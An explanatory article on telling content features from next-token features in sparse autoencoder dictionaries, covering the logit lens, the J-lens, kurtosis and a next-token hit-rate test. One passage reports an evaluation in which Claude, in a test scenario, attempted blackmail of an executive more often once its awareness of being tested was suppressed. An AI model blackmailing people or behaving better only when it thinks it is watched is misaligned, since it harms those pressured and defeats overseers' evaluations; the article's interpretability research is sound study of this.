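# Telling content features from next-token features in sparse autoencoder dictionaries

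## What a feature is and the two jobs it can do

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a language model to split that activity into many separate directions, called features. Researchers then try to work out what each feature represents. Some features are active while a text deals with a particular subject, such as legal limits or neuroscience. Others are active just before a particular word and make the model more likely to write it. This difference is harder to measure than to describe, because both kinds of feature can be active on a tiny share of a text and can be linked to the same few words.

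### What the model carries from layer to layer

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, each a word or piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary. OpenAI's GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, according to the blogger nostalgebraist's *interpreting GPT* (2020). At every position in a text, the model gives each token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next, and training adjusts the model to make those probabilities fit real text as closely as possible. To write, the model picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

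Between input and output, the model keeps a vector called the residual stream for each token position. A vector is a list of numbers, and in the largest GPT-2 this one has 1,600. It begins as the embedding, a learned vector for the token at that position. Each layer then computes something from the vector and adds the result to it. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Every layer reads from it and writes to it, and what one layer adds stays there unless another layer removes it. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by a fixed matrix, the unembedding, to get one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then converts these scores into probabilities.

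The vector at a given position has two uses. By the last layer, it must yield a prediction of the next token. It also carries information for later positions. Attention layers copy information forward, so something that a layer writes at the tenth token may matter only at the sixtieth. Elhage and colleagues believe that part of the stream's space is often devoted to tokens other than the current one. A feature can serve either use, and its presence in the stream doesn't show which.

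### The encoder and the decoder

Individual neurons make poor units for studying a network because one neuron can respond to many unrelated things. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. They explain this with superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction across many neurons. An SAE is an attempt to recover those directions.

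Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, a model made by Anthropic. Write x for the residual-stream vector at some position. The first half of the SAE, the encoder, computes an activation for each feature i:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Here eᵢ is a learned vector, bᵢ a learned number, and ReLU a function that replaces negative values with zero. The feature is on only where eᵢ · x exceeds −bᵢ, which therefore works as a threshold; elsewhere the activation is zero and the feature is off. The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the vector from whichever features are on:

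x̂ = c + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

The vector dᵢ is the feature's decoder direction, and c is a constant vector. Training makes two quantities small together: the squared distance between x and its reconstruction x̂, and a penalty on the total activation,

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

where λ sets how heavily activation costs. The penalty is what makes the autoencoder sparse. Templeton and colleagues built dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, and in each of them fewer than 300 features were active on an average token. In the smallest dictionary, then, an average feature fires on fewer than three tokens in ten thousand. The reconstructions explained at least 65 percent of the variance in the activity, which leaves up to 35 percent of it outside the dictionary.

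The encoder determines when a feature fires, and the decoder determines what it writes into the reconstruction. Their parameters are learned separately, so lowering bᵢ raises the threshold and makes the feature fire on fewer tokens without changing dᵢ. Training ties the two together loosely, because a feature lowers the reconstruction error only if it fires where the residual stream has a component along dᵢ. But where the model puts such a component, and for what purpose, depends on the model and the text, so no one can work it out from dᵢ alone.

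The training objective also does not sort features by purpose. Bricken and colleagues point out that the SAE learns only from the activations, not from a direction's effect on the model's output. They consider this an advantage because those effects can then serve as an independent check. In their view, a dictionary helps with interpretation only if a person can describe both when a feature is active and what its downstream effects are, and if the two descriptions agree. A feature for a topic and a feature for an upcoming word can each meet that standard, with quite different descriptions.

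### Reading a direction as a list of words

Examining the text on which a feature fires takes a large corpus and some time. A vocabulary projection is quicker and needs only the feature's decoder direction. It maps the direction onto the vocabulary, giving every token a score, and lists the tokens with the highest scores. If the top tokens are "limit", "limits" and "Limit", the natural guess is that the feature has something to do with limits.

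The older way to compute the projection is the logit lens, which nostalgebraist introduced in *interpreting GPT*. The idea was to take the residual stream partway through the model and apply the unembedding at once, as if the remaining layers did not exist. In GPT-2 the results were often sensible long before the last layer. After the words "GPT-3, an", for example, the intermediate guesses included "enormous" and "massive". Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, apply the same operation to a single feature. With U for the unembedding matrix and norm for the model's final normalisation step, the scores are

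scores = U · norm(dᵢ)

and the 20 tokens with the highest scores serve as the description of the feature.

This works only to the extent that the layers share a coordinate system. Each layer adds to the stream rather than replacing it, which gives some reason to expect directions to stay the same from one layer to the next, but no guarantee. As nostalgebraist noted, a model could rotate its vectors at every layer without losing information, and the logit lens would then produce nonsense. A milder form of this does happen in practice. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens fails to produce plausible predictions for BLOOM and GPT-Neo, and that even where it appears to work, its output is hard to interpret because representations drift across layers.

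The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, is a correction for that drift. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, developed it at Anthropic. Suppose someone adds a small amount of a direction to the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t. The later layers pass the change upward at position t, and attention also spreads it to positions after t. For small changes the effect on the model's final state is close to linear, and a matrix of partial derivatives, the Jacobian, describes it. A Jacobian from one prompt mixes two things, though: a direction's general tendency to make the model say a word, and whatever that particular prompt happens to do with the direction. Gurnee and colleagues keep the general tendency by averaging:

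J(ℓ) = average, over prompts, positions t and positions t′ ≥ t, of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

where h(ℓ, t) is the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t. They took the average over a thousand prompts of 128 tokens each, and in their default recipe the "final" state is the one just before the last layer, because the last layer sometimes added noise. The result is one matrix per layer. Leaving normalisation aside, the scores for a feature at layer ℓ are then

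scores = U · J(ℓ) · dᵢ

and the logit lens is the special case in which J(ℓ) is the identity matrix, which changes nothing.

The J-lens and the logit lens agree closely in the last few layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 but differ in earlier ones. On a prompt where the model had to reach "Mars" as an intermediate step before answering "red", the J-lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successively later layers, while the logit lens produced fragments such as "vah" and "valea" in the lower part of that range. The tuned lens, a third method, trains a separate map at each layer to match the model's final prediction. On the same prompt, it gave "red" from about two-fifths of the way up and ranked the intermediate steps lower. A projection fitted to the next token will tend to find next tokens, so it may mislead anyone trying to separate subjects from upcoming words.

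The J-lens avoids that fault, but it doesn't distinguish immediate effects from later ones, because it averages the effect at the present position with the effects at every later position. A prompt of 128 tokens contains 8,256 pairs of positions with t′ ≥ t, and t′ equals t in only 128 of them. (The effect within one of those 128 pairs is probably larger, since the residual stream carries a direction straight to the last layer at its own position.) A high score for "limit" therefore means that the direction tends to make the word more likely now or at some later point. Gurnee and colleagues also tried versions restricted to the present position or to later positions, and found them fairly consistent with the default at recovering the intermediate steps of a computation, but did not compare them as ways of sorting features. The logit lens shows what a direction would do to the next token if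 no later layer altered it, which is a large assumption for a feature in the middle of a model.

### Measuring how peaked a projection is

Some projections favour a few tokens strongly, and others spread thinly over the whole vocabulary. Gurnee and colleagues summarise the difference with excess kurtosis, which they write as κ. Take the scores of all N tokens, with mean m and standard deviation σ. Then

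κ = (1/N) Σ ((score − m) / σ)⁴ − 3

The fourth power heavily weights tokens far from the mean. Subtracting 3 makes the value zero for a normal distribution.

Suppose a vocabulary has 100,000 tokens whose scores follow a standard normal distribution, so their variance is 1, their average fourth power is 3, and κ is 0. If ten of the tokens scored 25 instead, they would add 10 × 25² / 100,000, or 0.0625, to the variance, making it about 1.062. They would also add 10 × 25⁴ / 100,000, or about 39.1, to the average fourth power, making it about 42.1. Dividing 42.1 by 1.062 squared and subtracting 3 gives a κ of about 34, nearly all of it due to one token in ten thousand. If the ten tokens scored 10 instead of 25, κ would be only about 0.9, and a single token at 25 would give about 3.8.

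Ten tokens at −25 produce the same κ as ten at +25, so a feature that strongly suppresses a few words looks as peaked as one that promotes them. A concept with no single-token name may leave a flat projection even if the feature tracks it perfectly; Gurnee and colleagues list the restriction to single tokens among the lens's shortcomings. κ is computed entirely from the decoder direction, so it gives no direct information about when the feature fires. In Claude, both kinds of feature have high κ.

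### One word, two features

Two features could both have "limit", "limits" and "Limit" at the top of their projections but be active in different places. One might be active throughout a passage about legal limits, even in stretches where the word never appears, while the other is active only where "limit" is the next token. Three invented snippets show how they would behave.

| Text so far | Next token | Feature for the subject | Feature for the next word |
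|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers on this road may not exceed 30 miles per | hour | active | off |
| The police stopped her for breaking the speed | limit | active | active |
| With a voice like that, the sky is the | limit | off | active |

A feature like the one in the third column is a content feature, which fires when the text invokes a concept, whether or not the word for it comes next. A feature like the one in the last column is a motor feature, which fires immediately before a specific token and promotes it. The middle row doesn't help tell them apart because its subject is also the next word. The evidence has to come from text like the other two rows, which is why Gurnee and colleagues, in their next-token test on Claude, looked at what follows a feature's strongest activations.

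Researchers use different names for these features, and the names are not quite synonyms. Gurnee and colleagues use both "motor" and "output" for next-token features, and call their main examples of content features "workspace-like", after a theory of consciousness in which many processes in the brain share one workspace. Other researchers call next-token features prediction features or "say X" features, where X is the promoted word. Arad and colleagues also use "output feature", a term they trace to earlier work by Paulo and co-authors, but they define it only by its effect. Turning the feature up must make its own top tokens more probable, regardless of when it fires in ordinary text. They contrast it with the "input feature", which fires on the same tokens that rank highest in its projection. This is narrower than a content feature, since an input feature for "limit" would fire on the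 word "limit" itself, while a content feature would also fire on "may not exceed".

An active content feature for "fraud" is evidence that the model is dealing with fraud, possibly without mentioning it in its output. An active motor feature for "fraud" shows only that the model is about to write the word, which a person inspecting the model could normally learn by reading the next token.

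## Claude's features: peaked projections shared by both kinds

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues investigated how much of what Claude represents internally is in a form the model could put into words. An SAE dictionary let them examine this one feature at a time, but a dictionary of a million features requires a test that doesn't rely on people reading the text where each feature fires. They used κ, the peakedness of a feature's J-lens projection, and found that it selects motor features along with the content features they were looking for.

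### Why a peaked projection points to a word

The J-lens gives each token t in the vocabulary a direction vₜ in the residual stream, which is the token's row of the matrix U · J(ℓ). On average over contexts, a small push along vₜ raises the score of token t more than an equal push in any other direction. A feature's projected score for token t is the dot product vₜ · dᵢ, so a vocabulary projection compares the feature's decoder direction dᵢ with every vₜ.

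Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of vectors that can be made by adding together a small number of these token directions, usually 25 at most, with no negative weights. The number is limited because a vocabulary has many more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so unlimited combinations can generally produce any vector, including any dᵢ. If a decoder direction lies close to a vector in the J-space, the feature has high scores for the few tokens involved and ordinary scores for the rest, and κ is large.

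κ only approximates this definition. A feature that suppresses "limit" can have a high κ too, but it generally lies outside the J-space because the sum allows no negative weights. Words longer than one token cause a different problem. When Claude read emails that gave it material for blackmail, the J-lens showed "black" and "ext", and on a question with photosynthesis as an unstated step, the best it showed was "phot". A feature for blackmail could therefore have a sharply peaked projection with only a fragment at the top.

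Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), the neuroscientists whose theory of a workspace in the brain inspired the study, also discuss peakedness in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a set of reviews that Anthropic invited. They suggest that spiky activity is to be expected from a continuous system that emulates discrete symbols. This explanation fits content features well, but it also fits next-token features, because a word that the model is about to write is a discrete symbol too.

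Gurnee and colleagues accordingly call high κ necessary but not sufficient for a workspace feature. If J_now(ℓ) is the part of J(ℓ) due to the present position and J_later(ℓ) the part due to later ones, a feature's scores are

U · J_now(ℓ) · dᵢ + U · J_later(ℓ) · dᵢ

A feature gets its peak from J_now if it makes the model write "limit" at once, and from J_later if it makes "limit" available for use further on. Some features may get a peak from both. Because κ depends only on the sum of J_now and J_later, it can't distinguish these cases.

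### Three groups of features

The content feature that Gurnee and colleagues describe most fully has the automatically generated label "numeric constraints and ranges". Its κ is 20.9, at the 99.9th percentile, and its top tokens include "limits", "Limit", "limit" and "lím". It fires on phrases such as "strictly positive", "in the range of 0, 1" and "restricted by a half-plane", which state a limit without using the word. Claude is also not about to write "limit" at those positions.

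The mixture of languages and spellings in that token list is only weak evidence that the feature represents a concept. A feature for one upcoming word might be expected to favour the one form that fits the sentence. But in the reviews by Dehaene and colleagues, Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, expects the English token for a word and its foreign equivalents to have quite similar directions. If they do, a push towards any one of them raises the scores of the others, and a motor feature for "limit" could produce much the same list.

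The motor features in the comparison also have high κ. Their projections don't distinguish them, so Gurnee and colleagues identify them by the tokens that follow their strongest activations. They acknowledge that they have no principled definition of what makes a representation "motor" rather than "workspace".

κ does separate both kinds from a much larger group of features whose projections are almost flat. One of these tracks the loop variable in a for-loop that counts down (κ = 0.3). Another responds to the digit that opens a range of page numbers in a scholarly reference (κ = 0.5), and a third to section headers in academic papers written in markdown, a simple formatting language (κ = 0.3). In each case, the top tokens have no apparent connection with the feature's meaning. Claude needs this kind of information to continue a citation or a program correctly, but rarely has a reason to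 name it. A low κ doesn't show that a feature plays no part in choosing the next token, however. A feature that slightly raised the probability of every noun would affect what Claude writes next and still have a flat projection.

### Same decoder, same κ

κ does not depend on the encoder, so two features at the same layer with the same decoder direction have the same κ, even if one fires throughout discussions of legal limits and the other fires only before the word "limit".

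This is a point of logic, and it might matter little in practice if a trained feature's decoder largely determined its encoder. There is some reason to expect the two to be related. Suppose the residual stream is x = a·d + r, where a is the strength of the feature and r is everything else, uncorrelated with a. The linear estimate of a with the smallest squared error uses the weights

e ∝ Σ⁻¹ d

where Σ is the covariance matrix of x. If x varied equally in every direction, e would be parallel to d. In real activity, e tilts away from d to avoid responding to other things that overlap with it. An SAE encoder does a similar job, with a threshold added. So κ does carry some information about firing: a feature with a peak at "limit" will tend to fire where the residual stream contains something in the "limit" direction.

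This doesn't show whether the word is about to appear. Suppose two features have encoders e₁ = d + 0.5p and e₂ = d + 0.5q, where d, p and q are perpendicular vectors of length 1. Both encoders align closely with d, with a cosine similarity of 0.89. Suppose also that p is present in text that states a numerical bound, and q in text where a set phrase lacks only its last word. If a passage's activation x has a component of 4 along d, 4 along p and none along q, then e₁ · x = 6 and e₂ · x = 4. With a threshold of 5 for both, only the feature with encoder e₁ fires. In a passage with q in place of p, only the feature with encoder e₂ fires, yet the two features have the same κ.

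Training would probably not produce this exact pair, because a single feature with encoder d and a threshold of 3 would fire on both passages and free a place in the dictionary. But that feature would serve both roles, and κ would not show this. The argument also holds when the decoders differ. Two features can have equally peaked projections while pointing at different words, so κ is a coarser description than the decoder direction it is computed from.

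Nanda gives a reason to expect content and motor uses to share directions. When a model reads "Michael Jordan", it looks up basketball, Chicago and other facts at the word "Jordan", before the text shows which will be relevant. Many circuits may later use the fact about basketball, including some that just output the word "basketball", and Nanda thinks it is efficient for all of them to rely on one consistent direction. That direction would act as a content feature at "Jordan" and as a motor feature after "plays the sport of".

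Gurnee and colleagues told Claude that someone might have implanted a thought in its activity and asked it to report what it detected. During the user's turn, they added the J-lens direction for "lightning" to the residual stream. Claude named lightning when it reported the thought, but the added direction did not make it write the word earlier in its reply. A J-lens direction has no encoder, so the researchers chose where it would be active. Whether and when Claude wrote the word depended on the context, which a projection does not include.

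There is also a mathematical argument that close alignment should favour motor features. It comes from an extension of the J-lens to words of several tokens. For each word w, Gurnee and colleagues had Claude write passages that stop just before w. They averaged the residual stream at the final position to get μ_w, subtracted the average μ over all words, and multiplied by an inverse covariance matrix:

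t_w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ_w − μ)

Here λ is a small number that keeps the inverse stable. The result is a linear discriminant, a direction that distinguishes passages in which w is about to appear from passages in which it is not. Stein's lemma connects it to the J-lens. For normally distributed x and a smooth function g,

average of ∇g(x) = Σ⁻¹ · average of g(x)(x − μ)

If g is the probability that w comes next, the left side is roughly the J-lens direction for w, and the right side is roughly the discriminant. In this idealised case, the direction that makes the model output w also best predicts that w comes next. A feature whose encoder and decoder both lay along this direction would fire just before w.

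The numeric-constraints feature does not do this, so the idealisation cannot hold in general. Gurnee and colleagues note that real activations are not normally distributed. The default J-lens also counts effects at all later positions, whereas the discriminant concerns only the next word. In practice, the discriminant sometimes returned the model's final answer in early layers and missed the intermediate concepts that the J-lens found.

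κ could still be useful evidence if one kind of feature were typically more peaked than the other. To find out, one would have to compare the distribution of κ among motor features with its distribution among content features. Gurnee and colleagues plot the share of features that pass a κ threshold, with and without motor features. That comparison shows how many motor features pass, but not how sharply peaked they are relative to the others.

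The same ambiguity affects experiments that remove a direction from the model. In a test scenario where Claude could blackmail an executive, Gurnee and colleagues removed the J-lens directions for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario". The share of runs in which Claude stated that it was being tested fell from 71 to 3 percent, and attempts at blackmail rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. They conclude that awareness of the test had been suppressing the blackmail. Nanda suspects that some of this effect is real, but suggests that part of the result may arise because the intervention just stops Claude from writing those words, and what Claude writes in its reasoning influences what it does next. If Claude uses the same direction to hold a concept and to write its word, removing that direction disrupts both.

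### How many features are peaked

Gurnee and colleagues calculated κ for a dictionary of one million features halfway through the model (layer 50 on a scale from 0 to 100). Most features had a low κ, but a long tail of features were sharply peaked. They compared this distribution with that of random directions matched in covariance.

This kind of baseline is necessary because a random direction need not have a κ of zero. Its scores across the vocabulary follow a normal distribution only if the token directions vₜ all have similar lengths. If half of them were twice as long as the rest, the scores would be an equal mixture of two normal distributions with variances of 1 and 4. The overall variance would be 2.5 and the average fourth power 25.5, which gives a κ of about 1.1 for a meaningless direction. Real features also use some parts of the residual stream more than others, and if the token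 directions are uneven in those parts, κ rises further. Matching the covariance gives the random directions the same bias, so that it doesn't count as evidence of a word.

The share of features above a κ threshold begins to rise about a third of the way through the model and peaks at about 15 percent of the dictionary after motor features are removed. In a dictionary of a million features, that would be 150,000. The numeric-constraints feature, at the 99.9th percentile, would be in the top 1,000, so most of the 150,000 must have much flatter projections. This example shows what a content feature can look like at its clearest and is not typical of the group.

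The 15 percent covers every feature that has a peaked projection and does not meet the criterion for a motor feature, so it is also not a count of content features. It could include a feature that responds only to the word "limit", or one that suppresses "limit". It may also miss content features for concepts without a single-token name. The study describes κ as necessary but not sufficient, so the figure is better read as a rough ceiling on the share of single-token content features at the layer where the figure peaks, provided that removing motor features didn't also remove many content features.

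### Broadcast results by κ group

According to workspace theory, many separate processes can use the workspace's contents. Gurnee and colleagues looked for a counterpart to this in Claude's weights by testing whether later components respond more strongly to directions with a high κ. If they do, peaked features would differ from others in how the model uses them as well as in how their projections look. What the result means for telling content features from motor features depends largely on which peaked features were tested.

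Gurnee and colleagues began with the MLP blocks, the parts of each layer that process every token position separately. To measure the gain of a direction, they fed it alone into the next layer's MLP block and divided the length of the output by the median length for random directions. They sorted SAE features into six groups by κ, from the top 1 percent to the bottom half, and sampled 2,000 from each. The top group had the highest gain, while the bottom half stayed near 1, the value for random directions. The J-lens directions reached a gain of about 10. In some layers, the top SAE group had an even higher gain, which they interpret as a sign that its directions come closer to the model's real workspace than directions tied to single tokens. They caution that gain is an approximation because an MLP block normally processes a direction together with everything else in the residual stream.

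In a separate test, Gurnee and colleagues took each neuron in an MLP block and found which of the 12,000 sampled features best matched its input weights, which determine what the neuron responds to. If neurons matched all six groups equally often, each group would account for about 17 percent of neurons. Where the effect was strongest, the top group accounted for 42 percent and the bottom half for 6 percent, with the others in order between them. Output weights, which determine what a neuron adds to the residual stream, followed the same order, but the effect was strongest in later layers.

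Gurnee and colleagues describe these groups only by κ percentile. They report the share of peaked features in each layer with and without motor features, but don't mention removing motor features for the broadcast tests. The top group may therefore contain any proportion of motor features, so the results show that peaked features have unusually strong connections, but not that content features in particular do.

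How much of the results motor features could explain depends on the measure. A group's gain is a median, so a few extreme cases can't produce it. If 30 percent of the top group were motor features, all with gains above the median, another 20 percent of the group would still have to be above it, and those would be other features. A few directions could have a large effect on the neuron test, because each neuron counts once, for its single best match, and a few directions could match many neurons. Gurnee and colleagues ran another test that addresses this weakness. For 500 directions from each population, they added up the squared similarities with neurons whose match was stronger than chance would explain, and then took the median. The κ groups were in the same order. But if most of the top group were motor features, even a median would mainly describe them.

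Motor features could bias the results in either direction. If a feature only promotes the next token, the unembedding can use it directly, so later neurons have little reason to respond to it. Including many such features would then make content features look less well connected than they are. But later MLP blocks may strengthen or correct a developing prediction, in which case motor features would have high gain too. Gurnee and colleagues connect the late peak in output weights with the preparation of a motor response. The results for input weights, which peak earlier, are therefore somewhat better evidence about content features.

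The method may also account for part of the relationship between κ and gain. J(ℓ) is an average of derivatives that pass through the same MLP blocks, so the token directions lean towards whatever those blocks amplify. A decoder direction close to a few token directions will tend to lean the same way, whatever the feature's purpose.

Evidence from attention heads, which copy information from one position to another, comes closer to separating the two uses. Gurnee and colleagues identified the 1 percent of heads in the middle layers that relay J-lens directions most strongly and faithfully. As a control, they rotated all the J-lens directions together at random, which preserves their arrangement but breaks their relation to the model's weights. No heads relayed the rotated directions as well. When the researchers switched off the selected heads, 67 percent of the top 25 J-lens tokens remained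 at the most affected layers, compared with 86 percent when they switched off random heads. Claude's most likely next token changed at only 5 percent of positions, compared with 2 percent for the random heads. Switching off the selected heads also reduced Claude's rate of reporting an implanted thought from 54 to 9 percent. The heads evidently matter more for words that Claude is holding than for the word it is about to write. However, because the researchers chose these heads using J-lens directions, the experiment shows what the directions can do, but not which SAE features in the top κ group do it.

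Nanda accepts the study's central claim that models store intermediate results in a kind of working memory, but he is less convinced by the evidence for its finer structure, including broadcast. He suspects that some of this evidence has other explanations or will not carry over to other models. He also notes that SAEs optimize only for sparsity, so their features would need further filtering before they could serve as a guide to the working memory. He and two co-workers built a J-lens for the open model Qwen 3.6 27B from 25 prompts. They reproduced several of the results, some of them weakly, but failed to reproduce those on poetry and arithmetic. A smaller reproduction, in Hugging Face's *J-Space* (2026), applied the lens to one prompt in Google's Gemma 3 4B and found "spiders" as an unstated step in working out how many legs a spider has. Both reproductions test the J-lens without sorting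 SAE features by κ, so they leave the 15 percent figure and the differences between κ groups untested outside Claude.

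## The next-token test on top activations

Gurnee and colleagues class a high-κ feature as motor if, in more than 10 percent of its strongest activations, the actual next token is among the feature's ten highest-scoring J-lens tokens. Their figure of about 15 percent for peaked non-motor features depends on this rule.

### The rule as a procedure

For a single feature, the test has five steps.

1. Run a corpus through the model and record the positions at which the feature fires most strongly. These are its top activations.
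2. Project the feature's decoder direction through the J-lens for its layer and list the ten tokens with the highest scores.
3. At each top activation, look up the token that comes next in the text.
4. Count a hit if that token is on the list.
5. Divide the hits by the number of top activations to get the next-token hit rate, and call the feature motor if the rate is above 10 percent.

The list in step 2 stays the same however strongly the feature fires. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) writes a token's J-lens score as a dot product divided by a positive scale factor that all tokens share, so the division doesn't change the tokens' order. A researcher needs to compute the list only once per feature, without reading the examples or intervening in the model.

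The appendix defining the rule gives the ten tokens and the 10 percent threshold, but not how many activations Gurnee and colleagues used per feature or whether several could come from the same document. It also includes no results for other thresholds and no comparison with labels that people assigned by reading the examples, so the rule has no published error rate.

*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) applied an older form of the test to neurons in MLP blocks. For each neuron, the study checked whether the next token in the text that activated it most strongly matched the top token in a projection of the neuron's output weights. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10, but from layer 11 the agreement rate rose quickly, to 3.5 percent. The study also recorded where the actual next token ranked in the projection. This rank retains information that the rule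 for Claude discards, because a cutoff at ten treats a next token ranked 11th the same as one ranked 50,000th.

Unlike κ, the hit rate can distinguish two features that have the same decoder direction but fire in different places. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, examined hundreds of SAEs and found distinct features with nearly identical decoder directions, especially among the features that account for most of the activation.

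### Three invented features

Suppose a researcher collects 50 top activations for each of three invented features.

| Invented feature | Tokens on its list | Hits in 50 | Hit rate | Result of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept of a limit | limit, limits, Limit | 1 | 2% | not motor |
| Finishing "Los Angeles" | Angeles | 46 | 92% | motor |
| Concept of a dog | dog, dogs, puppy | 7 | 14% | motor |

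The "limit" feature fires on phrases such as "no more than", like the numeric-constraints feature in Claude, and the word "limit" comes next only once in its top activations. The "Los Angeles" feature fires on "Los", and "Angeles" comes next in all but four of its top activations. The four exceptions are other places, such as Los Alamos. The rule classifies both features correctly, by a wide margin.

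The "dog" feature fires throughout passages about dogs, on words such as "leash" and "barked". The word "dog" is common in those passages, and in 7 of the 50 cases a word on the list happens to come next. Under the rule, the feature counts as motor even though no listed word followed the other 43 activations. A hit shows only that a listed word came next. A researcher can establish that the feature helped to produce the word only by changing the feature and measuring the output.

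Choosing the strongest activations probably makes this error more common. A feature for dogs is likely to fire most strongly in the passages most focused on dogs, where the word "dog" is also most frequent. Features for concepts that people usually mention by name are therefore more likely to be misclassified than features for concepts such as numerical limits, which a text can express for pages without using the word "limit". If so, removing motor features from Claude's dictionary also removed some content features, many of them for concrete nouns.

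Even with 46 hits, the feature might represent the city itself. It might fire hardest on "Los" because the model has just detected the name there, and "Angeles" would follow only because it completes the name. To tell the difference, the researcher could check whether the feature also fires on "Hollywood" or "LAX", but those activations may be too weak to be among the top 50.

With a threshold of 50 percent, the rule would no longer classify the "dog" feature as a motor feature, but it would still classify the one for "Los Angeles" as one. It would also miss genuine motor features whose word is one of several synonyms that could come next. How much this matters depends on the distribution of hit rates across the dictionary. If nearly all features had rates below 5 percent or above 60, any threshold in between would give about the same result. If the rates were spread evenly, the number of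 features classified as motor would depend mainly on the threshold the researcher chose. Running the rule at several thresholds would show which is the case.

Comparing the test's results with human judgments would also help, but a short label for a feature isn't enough. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) describes features in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, when the model has a choice about how to begin its reply. Features with automatic labels such as "user choices" detected the choice but had no effect on the reply. Features that did affect the reply's first word included one with "question" and "ask" among its top tokens. Its label, "questions and inquiries", sounds like the name of a concept. The study offers the labels only as illustration, and checking the next-token rule would require looking at what follows each activation.

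### Hits by luck

Some hits would occur even if a feature had nothing to do with the next token. Let b be the share of the corpus made up of tokens on the feature's list. If the feature fired without regard to what came next, the chance of exactly k hits in n independent activations would be

P(k) = C(n, k) bᵏ (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k activations out of n. With 50 activations, a rate above 10 percent takes at least six hits. If the ten tokens make up 2 percent of the text, six or more hits occur by luck about 0.05 percent of the time. This would still produce 500 false results in a dictionary of a million such features. If the ten tokens make up 10 percent of the text, luck is enough about 38 percent of the time.

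Ten ordinary nouns make up far less than 10 percent of a text, but a list that included "the" and a comma could reach that share. The lens can return tokens unrelated to a concept. *A Bag of Concepts?* (2026) used the J-lens to break down activations in open models and found that the top entries mixed tokenizer noise with meaningful words such as "noun" and "pronoun". If the lists for SAE features contain similar noise, common tokens could add chance matches, and useless fragments could take places that promoted words would otherwise have had.

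The number of activations also matters. The table below gives the chance that the rule flags a feature as motor, for each hit rate the feature would have over unlimited similar activations.

| Activations | Hits needed | True rate 5% | True rate 10% | True rate 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 9% | 26% | 62% |
| 20 | 3 | 8% | 32% | 79% |
| 50 | 6 | 4% | 38% | 95% |
| 200 | 21 | 0.1% | 44% | over 99.9% |

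With 20 activations, the rule flags about 8 percent of features whose true rate is 5 percent and misses about 21 percent of those whose true rate is 20 percent. With 200 activations, both errors almost disappear. Features with a true rate close to 10 percent remain hard to classify at any of these sample sizes.

A rarely active feature may not have 200 activations to examine. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), a study of automatic explanations for SAE features, took the ten highest-activating sentences for each feature, but some features had fewer than ten in the corpus. The next-token rule would be very sensitive with so few examples, because a single hit in nine activations exceeds 10 percent.

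Taking several activations from the same document reduces the effective sample size. Suppose the 50 activations come from ten documents, five from each, and the five from a document are either all hits or all misses. Hits in two documents are then enough to flag the feature. If each document has a 2 percent chance of supplying hits, the feature is flagged by chance about 1.6 percent of the time, more than 30 times as often as with independent activations. Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, avoided most of this problem when studying neurons that predict particular tokens. They ran 10,000 prompts through GPT-2, took only the highest activation in each prompt, and kept the 20 prompts with the highest values.

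A base-rate correction would replace the fixed threshold with the probability of getting at least the observed number of hits by chance, given the feature's own b. If a list makes up 10 percent of the text, the probability of 14 or more hits in 50 is about 0.03 percent, close to the probability of six or more when the list makes up 2 percent. The value of b has to come from real word frequencies. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* compares its 3.5 percent agreement with 0.0004 percent for a token picked at random from the vocabulary. That baseline is too low for a neuron whose top token is "the", which would match the next word far more often by chance.

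This correction makes the result for the "dog" feature worse. If its ten tokens make up 0.1 percent of the corpus, a hit rate of 14 percent is 140 times the base rate, so the corrected test flags the feature even more strongly. A better baseline would be the frequency of those tokens in the passages where the feature fires. If they made up 6 percent of those passages, 50 activations would give three hits on average by chance, and seven or more about 3 percent of the time. The feature's seven hits would still be slight evidence of a link with the next word, but across thousands of features, many would reach seven by chance. The baseline should also allow for grammar, since a feature that fires on adjectives will often fire just before a noun.

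Another way to avoid the problem is to use text whose wording is unrelated to the concept. Gurnee and colleagues told Claude to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". At "ook", in the middle of "crookedly", the J-lens gave "orange" across a range of layers and then, in the last few, "edly", the token Claude was about to write. A content feature for oranges that fired there would score no hits, because the sentence never mentions fruit. Gurnee and colleagues used this experiment to study what Claude can hold in mind, but similar prompts could also be used to check features that the rule had flagged.

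### Motor features that the rule can miss

Errors due to chance shrink as the number of activations grows, but others don't. The most obvious comes from word choice. A feature may push the model to write "film" where the text has "movie". If "movie" isn't on the feature's list, the test counts a miss, even though the feature acted as a motor feature. The 10 percent threshold allows many such misses, but a feature whose word has a dozen common alternatives could still fall below it.

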